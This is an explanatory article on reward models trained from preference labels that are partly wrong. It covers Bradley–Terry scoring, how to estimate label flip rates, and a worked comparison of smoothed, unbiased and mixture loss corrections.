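# Should reward models be told that some of their preference labels are wrong?

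## What a reward model learns from, and what it could be told

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, a single number that estimates how much people would like the answer. Chatbot developers build reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or tactful reply, but most people can pick the better of two replies. The developers collect many such picks, fit the reward model to them, and use its scores to train a second model, the one that talks to users. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, based on people's comparisons of short video clips. It became widely known through ChatGPT.

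Some of the picks are wrong. Raters overlook a false date, press the wrong button or, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, favour a confident tone over a correct answer. Developers often know that this happens, and may have an estimate of how often, without knowing which picks are wrong. Should they tell the reward model that some are, and would it make any difference?

### From comparisons to scores

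A rater typically sees a prompt with two answers and marks a position on a scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a five-step scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better"; some teams use eight steps, which leaves no room for a tie. Before training, most teams discard the strength of the judgement and keep only its direction, so one answer becomes "chosen" and the other "rejected". A preference label is therefore a record that a rater judged one of two answers to the same prompt to be better. Many teams that cannot afford human labels use a language model as the rater. Even when both answers are wrong, the label is a good one if it picks the less wrong of the two.

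*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), takes an example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback on language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, who was president at the time, and added that political positions change and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

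To turn such labels into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores and choices hang together. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which sports statisticians have used to rank teams. It makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

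The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer −0.5. The margin z is the score of the answer labelled better minus the score of the answer labelled worse. Here z is 2 and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the model predicts that about 88 raters in 100 would choose the Ramaphosa answer. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the margin or the prediction.

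Training lowers the ordinary loss, −log σ(z), averaged over all labels. For the Ramaphosa label, the loss is 0.13. If the rater had clicked on Zuma by mistake, the margin would be −2 and the loss 2.13. The rest of the argument depends mostly on the size of this loss's slope, 1 − σ(z), called the gradient weight, which measures how hard a single label pushes the margin during training. The correct label has a weight of 0.12 and the mistaken one 0.88, about seven times as much. A large weight is useful when the label is right and the model has yet to learn it, but the ordinary loss also gives a wrong label the most weight when the model has already learned the correct preference.

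A second label for the same pair would help, but reward models seldom get one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public chatbot league in which 130 models had played more than 26,000 matches each on average. In reward modelling, each answer normally appears in only one comparison. The reward model can still learn because a single network scores every answer, so what it learns from one pair carries over to similar ones. Any correction of a wrong label therefore has to come from what the network learns from similar pairs.

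Once the reward model is trained, the developer uses it to score the language model's answers, then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much. Errors in the preference labels can affect the language model through these scores. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), reward models tend to memorise the erroneous patterns in their data, and the later training amplifies the errors.

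Much of the evidence on wrong labels comes from direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a language model on the labels directly, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that, for a given strength β of the penalty, the reward for which a language model is optimal can be calculated from the model's own probabilities, up to a term that is the same for both answers to a prompt. Apart from that term, which cancels in the margin, an answer's reward is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since the start of training. DPO puts these implicit rewards into −log σ(z). Because the loss and the gradient weight as a function of the margin are the same as for a reward model, DPO experiments with wrong labels are also evidence about reward models. That evidence is not conclusive, because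 the two methods can differ in how much data they need and in how well they work when the assumed preference model is wrong, as Liu and colleagues note.

### Wavering, mistakes and disagreement

Papers on preference data use the word "noise" for several things that call for different treatment.

A rater may waver between two answers of nearly equal quality and choose differently on another day. The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for this. At a true margin of 0.2, it predicts that about 45 labels in 100 will favour the lower-scored answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. That rate corresponds to a Bradley–Terry margin of about 1.1, and the labels need no correction. But Ghafouri and colleagues warn that some raters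 waver because they have no preference, as when they must rate a routine greeting, and then there is no preference for the label to get right or wrong.

Mistakes, by contrast, do not become rarer as the choice gets easier. Under Bradley–Terry, only about 7 labels in 1,000 should go against the better answer at a margin of 5. A rater who slips one time in ten will produce about 100. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper that simulates both kinds of rater, points out that a wavering rater is noisy only on close comparisons, while a mistaken one mislabels easy and hard comparisons alike, producing labels "that no reward function can explain". The benchmark *B-Pref* (2021) gives its simulated raters separate settings for how closely their choices follow the true reward and for the probability, ε, that a choice is reversed.

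Raters who pay attention and make no mistakes can still disagree because they want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgements behind two public datasets in which several people had compared each pair of answers. Raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One model wrote 356 words on factors to consider, and another wrote 53 words saying that it depends on the person. Which answer is better depends on how much the reader wants to read. After analysing samples by hand, the team concluded that matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt had influenced over 75% of the disagreements. Errors in the answers, which some raters may miss or mind less than others, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and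 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

The Bradley–Terry model has no separate term for disagreement between raters. Sun and colleagues derive its formula by assuming that every answer has one true value, which each rater sees through a randomly drawn personal bias. A 60 to 40 split then means that the two answers are close in value, but the same split arises if 60 people strongly prefer the short answer and 40 strongly prefer the long one. A single label per pair is not enough to distinguish these cases. Raters who share the same values can also disagree about what "helpful" means. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. They suggest personalised models for differences in values and better instructions for differences in interpretation.

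A label counts as flipped only if it mistakenly points to the wrong answer, and the flip rate ε is the share of labels that do. Papers differ on whether to separate such errors from disagreement. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) lists disagreement and subjective judgement among the causes of "annotation errors", and *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) counts ambiguous pairs as noisy along with incorrect ones. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does separate error from disagreement, but it uses "disagreement" for cases where raters agree on which answer is better and differ on how good each one is. A developer who counts every dissenting label as an error, and gives the reward model the total as a flip rate, in effect tells it to discount a minority's taste.

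### One thousand labels, two hundred of them wrong

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 preference labels are flipped, so ε = 0.2, and, for simplicity, that all the pairs are clear-cut. The developer can be in one of three positions when training starts.

In the first case, which is the normal one, the learner isn't told that any labels may be wrong. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used training library, lists the assumed probability of a wrong label as an optional DPO setting between 0 and 0.5, with a default of 0. PyTorch's code describes the same setting as "uncertainty about the labels" and also sets it to 0 by default. The ordinary loss then treats the 200 flipped labels as real inconsistency in the preferences. If the model had already reached a margin of 3 in the right direction on every pair, the 800 correct labels would push the margin up with a combined weight of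 about 38, and the 200 wrong ones would pull it down with about 191. The two balance at a margin of 1.39, where σ is 0.8. The model still ranks the right answer first, but it scores clear-cut pairs as fairly close.

That calculation forces all pairs to share one margin, but with enough training a large network can fit each label separately, including the 200 wrong ones. The ranking then gets worse. Designers of reward models worry about this memorising, and a warning about wrong labels might be useful here.

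In the second position, the developer tells the learner that about 200 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, but not which ones. This unlocalized warning gives every label the same 80% chance of being right, so on its own it offers no reason to treat any label differently from another. If the learner multiplied all gradient weights by 0.8, it would just take slightly smaller training steps. If it shrank all scores by the same factor, later training would behave as though the penalty for straying were heavier. Neither change would affect which answer in a pair ranks higher. The warning can alter the ranking only if the learner combines it with what the other labels have taught it, so that a label that contradicts a large, well-supported margin counts for less than one that agrees with it. Corrected losses attempt this in different ways, and some hardly do it at all.

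The idea dates from the start of the modern method. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a human responds at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people have a constant probability of error that does not fall to zero when the difference in reward becomes extreme. Half of the random responses would be right by luck, so the assumption amounts to a flip rate of about 5%. It replaces σ(z) with 0.9σ(z) + 0.05, which never drops below 0.05, so a flipped label can no longer produce an enormous loss. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that they did not explain the choice of 10%. It also tried a version that estimates the share of random responses from the preference data. A learner may therefore arrive at the rate without anyone supplying it, in which case the warning adds less.

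In the third position, the developer has localized information, or evidence about how reliable a particular label, rater or kind of comparison is. Suppose a check marks 250 of the 1,000 labels as doubtful, and 150 of those are wrong. A marked label then has a 60% chance of being wrong, and an unmarked one less than 7%. The developer can drop the marked labels, send them to a second rater or give them less weight. A check can be useful without being very accurate; this one misses 50 errors and marks 100 correct labels.

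The question is whether warning the model that some labels are wrong, without saying which, changes the relative gradient weights of individual labels, and whether that change makes the model rank new pairs of answers more accurately. Accuracy here has to mean agreement with correct labels, because a model that reproduces the raters' mistakes will score well on test labels that contain the same mistakes.

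A developer can "tell" a model something in several ways. One is to change the loss, as in the 2017 example. Another is to add a field to each record, such as how strongly the rater preferred the chosen answer. Lambert recounts that Meta did this for its Llama 2 models by subtracting from the margin a term m that reflects the strength of the preference, so that the loss became −log σ(z − m). In a hypothetical case with ratings from 1 to 5, a chosen answer rated 5 and a rejected one rated 2 could give m = 3, and the chosen answer would then need a lead 3 points larger to reach the same loss. Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Such a field varies from record to record, so it carries localized information, unlike a single number in the loss. Where a language model does the judging or reads labelled examples before it answers, the developer can also write in the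 prompt that some of the labels are wrong. This leaves the loss unchanged, and its effect depends on how the model interprets it.

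## Measuring how many labels are wrong

A developer who wants to warn a reward model about wrong labels will usually want to say how many are wrong. Counting them directly would require a second, correct set of labels, and a developer who had one would train on it instead. Developers therefore have to estimate the flip rate, the share of labels that are wrong, and the estimate can depend heavily on the method.

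### Agreement between raters

Suppose two people label the same pairs and each errs at rate ε, independently of the other. They disagree when exactly one of them errs:

disagreement = ε(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)ε = 2ε(1 − ε)

If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, each rater's error rate, ε, is about 0.16. Each is then right 84% of the time, but they agree less often than that because a mistake by either one usually makes them disagree. For any agreement rate A, ε = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2.

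Agreement varies considerably across recent datasets. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, experts spent over an hour on a typical comparison of work from their own occupation and agreed with each other 71% of the time. That would put ε at about 0.18. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, reports nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 pairs, or an ε of about 0.11. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, had ten researchers judge which of two crystals had the flatter electronic band. Pairs of experts agreed on 86.5% of comparisons on average, which implies an ε of about 0.07.

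Not every published figure fits the formula. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for its 40,476 human-labelled pairs, which discounts chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Ties also make the formula harder to apply. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares AI-generated research ideas, two people gave the same verdict on 44% of comparisons but contradicted each other on only 10%. The formula has no solution at 44%, because even two people choosing at random between two options would agree half the time. If a tie counts as compatible with either choice, agreement is 90% and ε is about 0.05.

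Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose two raters label 100 pairs. On ten of them, a confident but false answer fools both raters, and each rater also gets ten of the other 90 wrong at random. Each has made 20 mistakes, but they will disagree on only about 18 pairs, so the formula will give an ε of 0.10, half the true rate. Shared mistakes are a particular worry with AI raters. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other on over 90% of pairs, more often than people did, but this may be because the models are more accurate or because they make the same mistakes.

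Differences of taste, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If two raters make no mistakes but prefer different options on 30 of 100 pairs, the formula gives an ε of 0.18 even though none of the labels are wrong. Wavering on close calls has a similar effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 simulated labels from the Bradley–Terry model without adding any mistakes, and 33.6% of them still favored the lower-scoring option.

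It can be hard to tell a shared mistake from a shared standard. Okabe and colleagues had a numerical score for flatness and first treated each expert's departures from it as errors. If two experts err independently at rates e₁ and e₂, they should disagree on a share e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁) of comparisons. Actual disagreement was lower for 44 of the 45 pairs of experts, partly because some comparisons are hard for everyone. But when the team simulated experts who found the same comparisons hard and had no shared standard, disagreement fell below the predicted level by only half as much, on average, as it did among the real experts. None of the 400 simulations matched the real gap. The team concludes that the experts share a criterion that the score misses. If the score were correct, the same results would mean that the experts made the same mistakes.

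### Asking the same rater twice

Having the same person judge twice removes differences between people from the comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, then judged them again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". If errors in the two judgements are independent, 68% implies a flip rate of 0.20. That estimate is probably too high, because some people will have been nearly indifferent and a move to "about the same" counted as a change.

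The method can also miss errors. A rater who remembers the first choice, or who believes the same false claim both times, looks consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" also looks consistent. They recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, a 5% repetition rate adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

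Their own evidence of inconsistency comes from ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, not from choices between two answers. One PRISM rater saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated the answer 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Across prompts the team judged equivalent, 17% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

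Such inconsistency does not always average out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. In their detailed account, which uses simulated panels of five raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half served and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. None of these figures is a flip rate, because a consistent rater may be consistently too strict. No one has tested whether removing any raters would improve a reward model.

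### Checking a sample against a better judge

The most direct way to estimate how many labels are wrong is to have an expert relabel a random sample, provided that the expert is right. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) used language models as the experts to audit HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset with 160,800 training pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found fault with 14.9% of randomly chosen training records and 18.4% of test records.

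Those percentages somewhat overstate the flip rate. Of the flawed training records that the team later corrected, about a quarter had two bad answers, and the rest had the preference reversed. If the random records divide in the same way, about 11% of the training labels are flipped. The sample also has to be random, because 32.4% of the records that the team's filter had marked as suspicious were flawed.

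The choice of judge matters at least as much. When two other language models re-examined the test pairs Gemini had judged, any two of the three judges agreed on only 60 to 68% of them. Of the 191 errors Gemini had found, at least one of the other models confirmed 118, and both confirmed 38.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* gives a very different figure for HH-RLHF, 39%. Its estimates for other public datasets run from 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF to 48% for SHP. Counting every disagreement between a model and a label as a labelling error would give a figure near 39%, since the three models that Song and colleagues tested disagreed with the human label on about 37% of test pairs, but in those cases the model may be wrong instead of the label. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) selected 50 items from among those that the ten best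 models on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, most often missed. Three annotators relabelled each item, and their majority verdict matched the original label 98% of the time.

People can also be wrong more than half the time. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined human comparisons of a simulated robot hand, where the true reward is known. In two datasets, the labels contradicted that reward 55% and 60% of the time. Measuring how often raters agree would not have revealed this, because two raters who err independently at rate ε disagree 2ε(1 − ε) of the time, which is the same for an error rate of 60% as for 40%.

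### Why labels alone may not be enough

It would be convenient if a reward model could work out the flip rate during training. With a flat rate ε, the chance that a label favours answer A becomes

P(label favours A) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(d), where d = score of A − score of B

This pulls every prediction towards 50%. Shrinking all the scores does the same, and for most pairs the two effects look alike:

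| Score difference d | No flips | 20% flipped | No flips, scores shrunk to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 57% |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 65% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 95% |

Only very easy pairs, like those in the last row, tell them apart, because slips do not become rarer as the choice gets easier.

A reward model can fit the labels in even more ways than the table suggests, because it also sets the scores. If raters favour A in 80% of comparisons of a certain kind, a modest score margin with no flipped labels fits this as well as a huge margin with 20% flipped. But the labels do cap a flip rate that is the same for every pair. It cannot exceed 3% if raters favour one side 97% of the time on some recognisable kind of pair. To estimate the rate itself, the developer has to know that some pairs are so easy that only a slip could produce the wrong label.

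*RoLNiP* (2023) applies this idea to labels that record whether two examples belong to the same class. It trains a network on the noisy labels, finds the pair the network is most confident about, and assumes that the true label of that pair is certain. It then treats any remaining doubt as label error, so a top probability of 0.84 would mean an error rate of 16%. If the network were overconfident, the estimated rate would be too low.

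A developer can also plant obvious pairs, such as a good answer next to gibberish, and count how often raters pick the wrong one. This mainly measures lapses of attention. A rater who never picks gibberish may still overlook a false date, so the error rate on planted pairs can be well below the rate on other pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency persisted among raters who had passed attention checks.

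Okabe and colleagues instead estimate the rate from the whole dataset. They fit a reward model to four fifths of the comparisons and use the remaining fifth to estimate the flip rate and the scale of the scores together, repeating this until every comparison has been held out. They need held-out comparisons because the model fits its training labels almost perfectly, including the mistakes, which would make the rate look too low. For 3,504 expert labels, the estimate was 5%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 9.2%. To test the method, the team reversed known shares of labels that a formula had produced. The method estimated shares of 0, 5, 10 and 20% as 1.6, 3.5, 9.5 and 27.8%. The estimate depends on how accurately the margins are approximated. With a cruder approximation, the same expert labels appeared to be 20% wrong.

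Comparisons leave a similar gap in models that predict both an average score for each answer and a spread, which represents disagreement among raters. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every average and every spread leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. They add two anchor labels per answer, which record whether its quality clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose an answer clears a bar at 0 with probability 84% and a bar at 1 with probability 50%. If quality follows a normal distribution, the average must be 1 and the standard deviation 1. The anchors came from an outside reward model or an AI judge, and they improved reward modelling on four datasets with split votes. They give some information about how good an answer is in absolute terms, which comparisons lack, but they do not measure the flip rate,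 and a biased judge would pass on its bias.

### Choosing the rate by trial

A developer can also skip the estimate, train with several values of ε, and keep the one that does best on held-out pairs. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tunes the methods it compares this way, trying three to seven values for each. Because its data are simulated, it can use correct labels for the held-out fifth, which real developers seldom have. If the held-out labels contain random flips, the better model still tends to score higher, but by a smaller margin. If the flips follow a pattern, the comparison can favour a model that has learned the raters' mistakes.

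The best-performing value of ε need not equal the share of wrong labels. A high ε may do well only because it reduces overfitting. The trial should also include zero, because in the simulations, methods that assumed some labels were flipped lost accuracy when none were.

### What wrong labels do to a test score

Wrong labels in a test set distort the measured accuracy of every model. If a model is right with probability a, and its mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, then

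measured accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

With 20% of test labels flipped, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, with 72 points from matching correct labels and 2 from matching wrong ones. A perfect model scores 80%. Differences between models also shrink, so a 5-point improvement is measured as 3 points.

A developer who knows ε can reverse the calculation. *TripScore* (2025), which evaluates AI-written travel plans, does this for choices among three options. It infers from 71.7% agreement between people that each person is right 83.9% of the time, and uses that rate to correct a model's measured accuracy from 60.3% to 68.9%.

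The same reasoning shows that a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. In *GDPval*, the automated grader agrees with experts 66% of the time, and experts agree with each other 71% of the time. If the experts err independently 18% of the time, an expert is right 82% of the time and the grader about 75%. A perfect grader would then match a single expert's verdict 82% of the time, more often than another expert would. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) derives a similar result for essay marks and predicts that this gap will widen as the human markers become less reliable.

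The correction requires an estimate of ε. A model could score 74% because it is right 90% of the time but 20% of the labels are flipped, or because it is right 74% of the time and the labels are perfect. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) concludes that one label per item from raters of unknown reliability is generally not enough to determine accuracy, and that developers need repeated or adjudicated labels, or further assumptions.

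The test set can be repaired instead, but a partial repair changes little. When Song and colleagues corrected or removed the 191 errors they had found in the HH-RLHF test set, the measured accuracy of a model trained on the original data rose from 68.5% to 69.2%. They had checked only the 450 most suspicious of 8,552 pairs. If 18% of the pairs contain errors, as their random sample suggests, most of the errors remain.

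The 80% ceiling holds only if the model's mistakes are unrelated to the raters'. A model that has learned the raters' habits can exceed 80%, but to score 85% on such a test set it must reproduce at least a quarter of the wrong labels.

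## Three ways to put an error rate into the loss

A developer who estimates that one label in five is wrong can put that error rate, ε, into the loss in three standard ways. All three use the same ε, and none includes information about individual labels. Yet they can give the same label very different gradient weights, and one loss may raise a margin that another lowers.

The losses are easier to compare when every gradient weight has the same form:

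gradient weight = target − σ(z)

Here σ(z) is the probability the model currently gives to the recorded preference, and the target is the value the label pushes that probability towards. The ordinary loss has a target of 1, so its weight is 1 − σ(z). Each correction replaces the 1 with a different number.

### Smoothed loss: splitting each label

If a label for answer A has an 80% chance of being right, the developer can train on 0.8 of a label for A and 0.2 of a label for B:

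smoothed loss = (1 − ε)[−log σ(z)] + ε[−log σ(−z)]

Reversing a label changes the sign of its margin, and the ordinary losses of a label and its reverse always differ by exactly z, because −log σ(−z) = −log σ(z) + z. The formula therefore shrinks to the ordinary loss plus a straight line:

smoothed loss = −log σ(z) + εz

gradient weight = (1 − ε) − σ(z) = σ(−z) − ε

At ε = 0.2, the target is 0.8 for every label. The weight reaches zero when σ(z) is 0.8, at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), or 1.39. Above that margin the weight is negative, so training pulls the margin back down. The margin where the weight reaches zero falls as the error rate rises, from 2.20 at ε = 0.1 to 0.41 at ε = 0.4.

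Eric Mitchell, one of the designers of DPO, named this loss conservative DPO in 2023. Chowdhury and colleagues connect it to label smoothing, an established technique for reducing overfitting, and note that another team used the same loss to train reward models.

The stopping point limits the damage when a network memorises labels one at a time, because a memorised flip ends up with a margin of 1.39 in the wrong direction instead of a much larger one. But smoothing doesn't undo the effect of flips on the scores. If clear-cut pairs share one margin and 80% of their labels are right, the flipped labels already lower σ to 0.8 under the ordinary loss. Smoothing pulls the probability further towards 50%, so the smoothed loss is lowest at σ = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is a margin of only 0.75.

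### Unbiased loss: cancelling the flips on average

The unbiased loss moves the scores in the opposite direction. The aim is a corrected loss C whose average over random flips equals the loss that clean labels would have given. Write L(z) for the ordinary loss, −log σ(z). A clean label with margin z stays as it is with probability 1 − ε and turns into a label with margin −z with probability ε, so C has to satisfy

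(1 − ε)C(z) + εC(−z) = L(z)

The same condition holds with z and −z exchanged. That makes two equations with two unknowns, and solving them gives

C(z) = [(1 − ε)L(z) − εL(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

Since L(−z) = L(z) + z, this too is the ordinary loss with a straight line added, but the line now slopes the other way:

unbiased loss = −log σ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε)

gradient weight = σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε)

For example, a pair with a margin of 3 in the right direction has a clean loss of 0.05. With ε = 0.2, its corrected loss is −0.95 if the label is correct and 4.05 if it is flipped. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these average to 0.05, so the errors cancel on average even though the individual losses fall far below or above the clean loss.

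The method comes from ordinary classification, where a label might mark an email as spam or not spam. In 2013 Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived it for any bounded loss and allowed each class its own flip rate. Preference labels usually need only one rate, since it is arbitrary which answer counts as A. An earlier attempt corrected the hinge loss, another common classification loss, but the result was non-convex, so training could get stuck in a false minimum. Natarajan and colleagues showed that the logistic loss avoids this problem, because the correction in the formula above only adds a straight line to the loss, which doesn't change how the curve bends. In 2024 Chowdhury, Natarajan and a colleague brought the method to DPO as robust DPO, and they point out that the same formula works for a separate reward model.

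At ε = 0.2, the target of the unbiased loss is 1.33. No probability can reach that, so the weight never falls to zero. This is harmless when right and wrong labels act on a shared margin, because their gradients cancel at the margin that clean labels would have produced. If a large network can fit each label separately, the gradients don't cancel. Every label, flipped or not, keeps increasing its own margin, and the loss falls without limit, from −0.95 at a margin of 3 to about −10 at a margin of 30. The unbiased loss therefore promotes overfitting, which the developer has to limit by other means, such as stopping early or penalising large scores.

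### Mixture loss: the probability of the recorded label

The mixture loss starts from a different quantity, the probability of the label that the rater actually left behind. A label for A can arise in two ways. Either the rater preferred A and recorded it correctly, or the rater preferred B and a slip reversed the record:

P(recorded label) = (1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)

mixture loss = −log P(recorded label)

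Taking the slope with respect to z gives the gradient weight:

gradient weight = (1 − 2ε)σ(z)σ(−z) / P(recorded label) = w − σ(z)

where w = (1 − ε)σ(z) / P(recorded label)

By Bayes' rule, w is the probability that the label is right, given the error rate and the model's current scores. "Right" here means that the label matches what the rater would have recorded without a slip. The rule is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

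log-odds that the label is right = z + log((1 − ε)/ε)

With a 20% error rate, every label starts with log-odds of 1.39 of being right, and adding the model's margin gives the final log-odds for that label. A label with a margin of −1.39 is as likely to be wrong as right. At a margin of −3, the final log-odds are −1.61 and w is 0.17.

The smoothed loss has the same gradient weight except that w stays fixed at 1 − ε. Chowdhury and colleagues derive it from the mixture loss by replacing the logarithm of an average with the average of two logarithms, which never lowers the loss. With ε = 0.2 and a margin of −3, the smoothed loss is 2.45 and the mixture loss is 1.48. The mixture loss on a label stays below −log 0.2, or 1.61, however strongly the model's scores contradict that label, whereas the ordinary loss has no upper limit.

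Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017 that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which gives a mixture loss with ε = 0.05. The loss on a single label can't exceed −log 0.05, or 3.0, and at a margin of −3 a label has a weight of 0.44 instead of the 0.95 it would have without the assumption. They list the assumption among several changes that had helped in early experiments, but none of the six variations they went on to compare tests it on its own. Those comparisons could hardly have measured its value, since they used synthetic labels that always followed the true reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* fits the share of random answers to data and writes it as the logistic function of a free constant, which keeps it between 0 and 1.

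### The same labels under four losses

With ε = 0.2, the gradient weights are:

| Loss | Target | Label contradicts the model (z = −3) | Model undecided (z = 0) | Label agrees with the model (z = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Smoothed | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Unbiased | 1.33 | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Mixture | w = 0.17, 0.80, 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

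Relative weights matter more than absolute ones, because a developer can always rescale the training steps. Under the ordinary loss, a label that strongly contradicts the model counts 1.9 times as much as one on which the model is undecided. Smoothing raises that ratio to 2.5, although it is meant to make training more cautious, and the unbiased loss lowers it to 1.5. Under the mixture loss the ratio is only 0.4, because this is the only one of the four losses that uses the overall error rate to treat particular labels as doubtful.

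Chowdhury and colleagues describe the unbiased loss as more aggressive than the others, since it adds the same amount to every weight. It pushes the model harder toward every label, including the flipped ones, but most labels are correct. Part of the aggression is only a matter of scale. Multiplying the loss by 1 − 2ε does not move its minimum, and it turns the three weights into 0.77, 0.50 and 0.23, which are more equal than the ordinary 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05. As ε approaches 0.5, all three weights approach 0.5, and training becomes something like counting votes.

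The thousand labels from earlier, with 200 of them wrong, show what the weights add up to. Suppose again that the model has already reached a margin of 3 in the right direction on every pair. The rounded totals are:

| Loss | Push from 800 correct labels | Push from 200 flipped labels | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +38 | −191 | −153 |
| Smoothed | −122 | −151 | −273 |
| Unbiased | +305 | −257 | +47 |
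| Mixture | +28 | −24 | +4 |

Under the smoothed loss, even the correct labels lower the margin, because a margin of 3 is above the stopping point. The unbiased and mixture losses still raise it. The unbiased total of 47 is the same as 1,000 clean labels would give under the ordinary loss.

In both of the last two rows, a flipped label weighs 3.4 times as much as a correct one, just under the four to one by which correct labels outnumber flipped ones. The ratios match because, for any pair, the mixture weight equals the unbiased weight times a factor that depends only on the size of the margin, not on which way the label points. The factor is 0.36 at a margin of zero and 0.09 at a margin of 3 in either direction. So, within a pair, the mixture loss doesn't favour the label that agrees with the model any more than the unbiased loss does. It gives less weight to all pairs whose scores are already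 far apart, where an opposing label is most likely to be an error and an agreeing one teaches the model little.

Chowdhury and colleagues list bias as a drawback of both the mixture and the smoothed loss, because neither averages out to the clean loss. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with correct flip rates, the mixture loss on flipped data is minimised by the same scores as the ordinary loss on clean data. Both are right, because the mixture loss has a biased value but is still minimised by the right scores if the model is flexible enough to represent the true preferences. If the model isn't, the mixture loss can lead to different scores from those that clean labels would have produced, while the unbiased loss still targets the same scores. The smoothed loss's bias matters more, because it shifts the scores even in a perfectly flexible model.

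With random flips on fewer than half the labels and unlimited data for every pair, all four losses rank each pair correctly, even when the scores shrink. But a reward model needs one set of scores that fits all pairs at once. Suppose A is truly 1 point better than B, and B 1 point better than C. With 20% flips, the ordinary loss pulls the margins for A against B and B against C towards 0.57 each, which implies 1.14 for A against C. The labels that compare A with C directly pull that margin towards 0.99. No set of scores matches all three margins, so the fitted scores are a compromise that depends on which comparisons are in the data.

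### Where the doubt comes from

The mixture loss cannot identify doubtful labels from the error rate alone. At the start of DPO training, the language model has not yet changed, so every margin is zero. Every w is then 0.8 and every weight is 0.30, so including the error rate only makes the training steps smaller. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains with a version of this loss and notes that it acts as label smoothing at this stage. Differences appear only once the model has learned enough to contradict some labels, which can take a while in DPO. With the default setting of β = 0.1 in Hugging Face's library, a margin of −3 requires the rejected answer's log-probability to have risen by 30 more than the chosen answer's.

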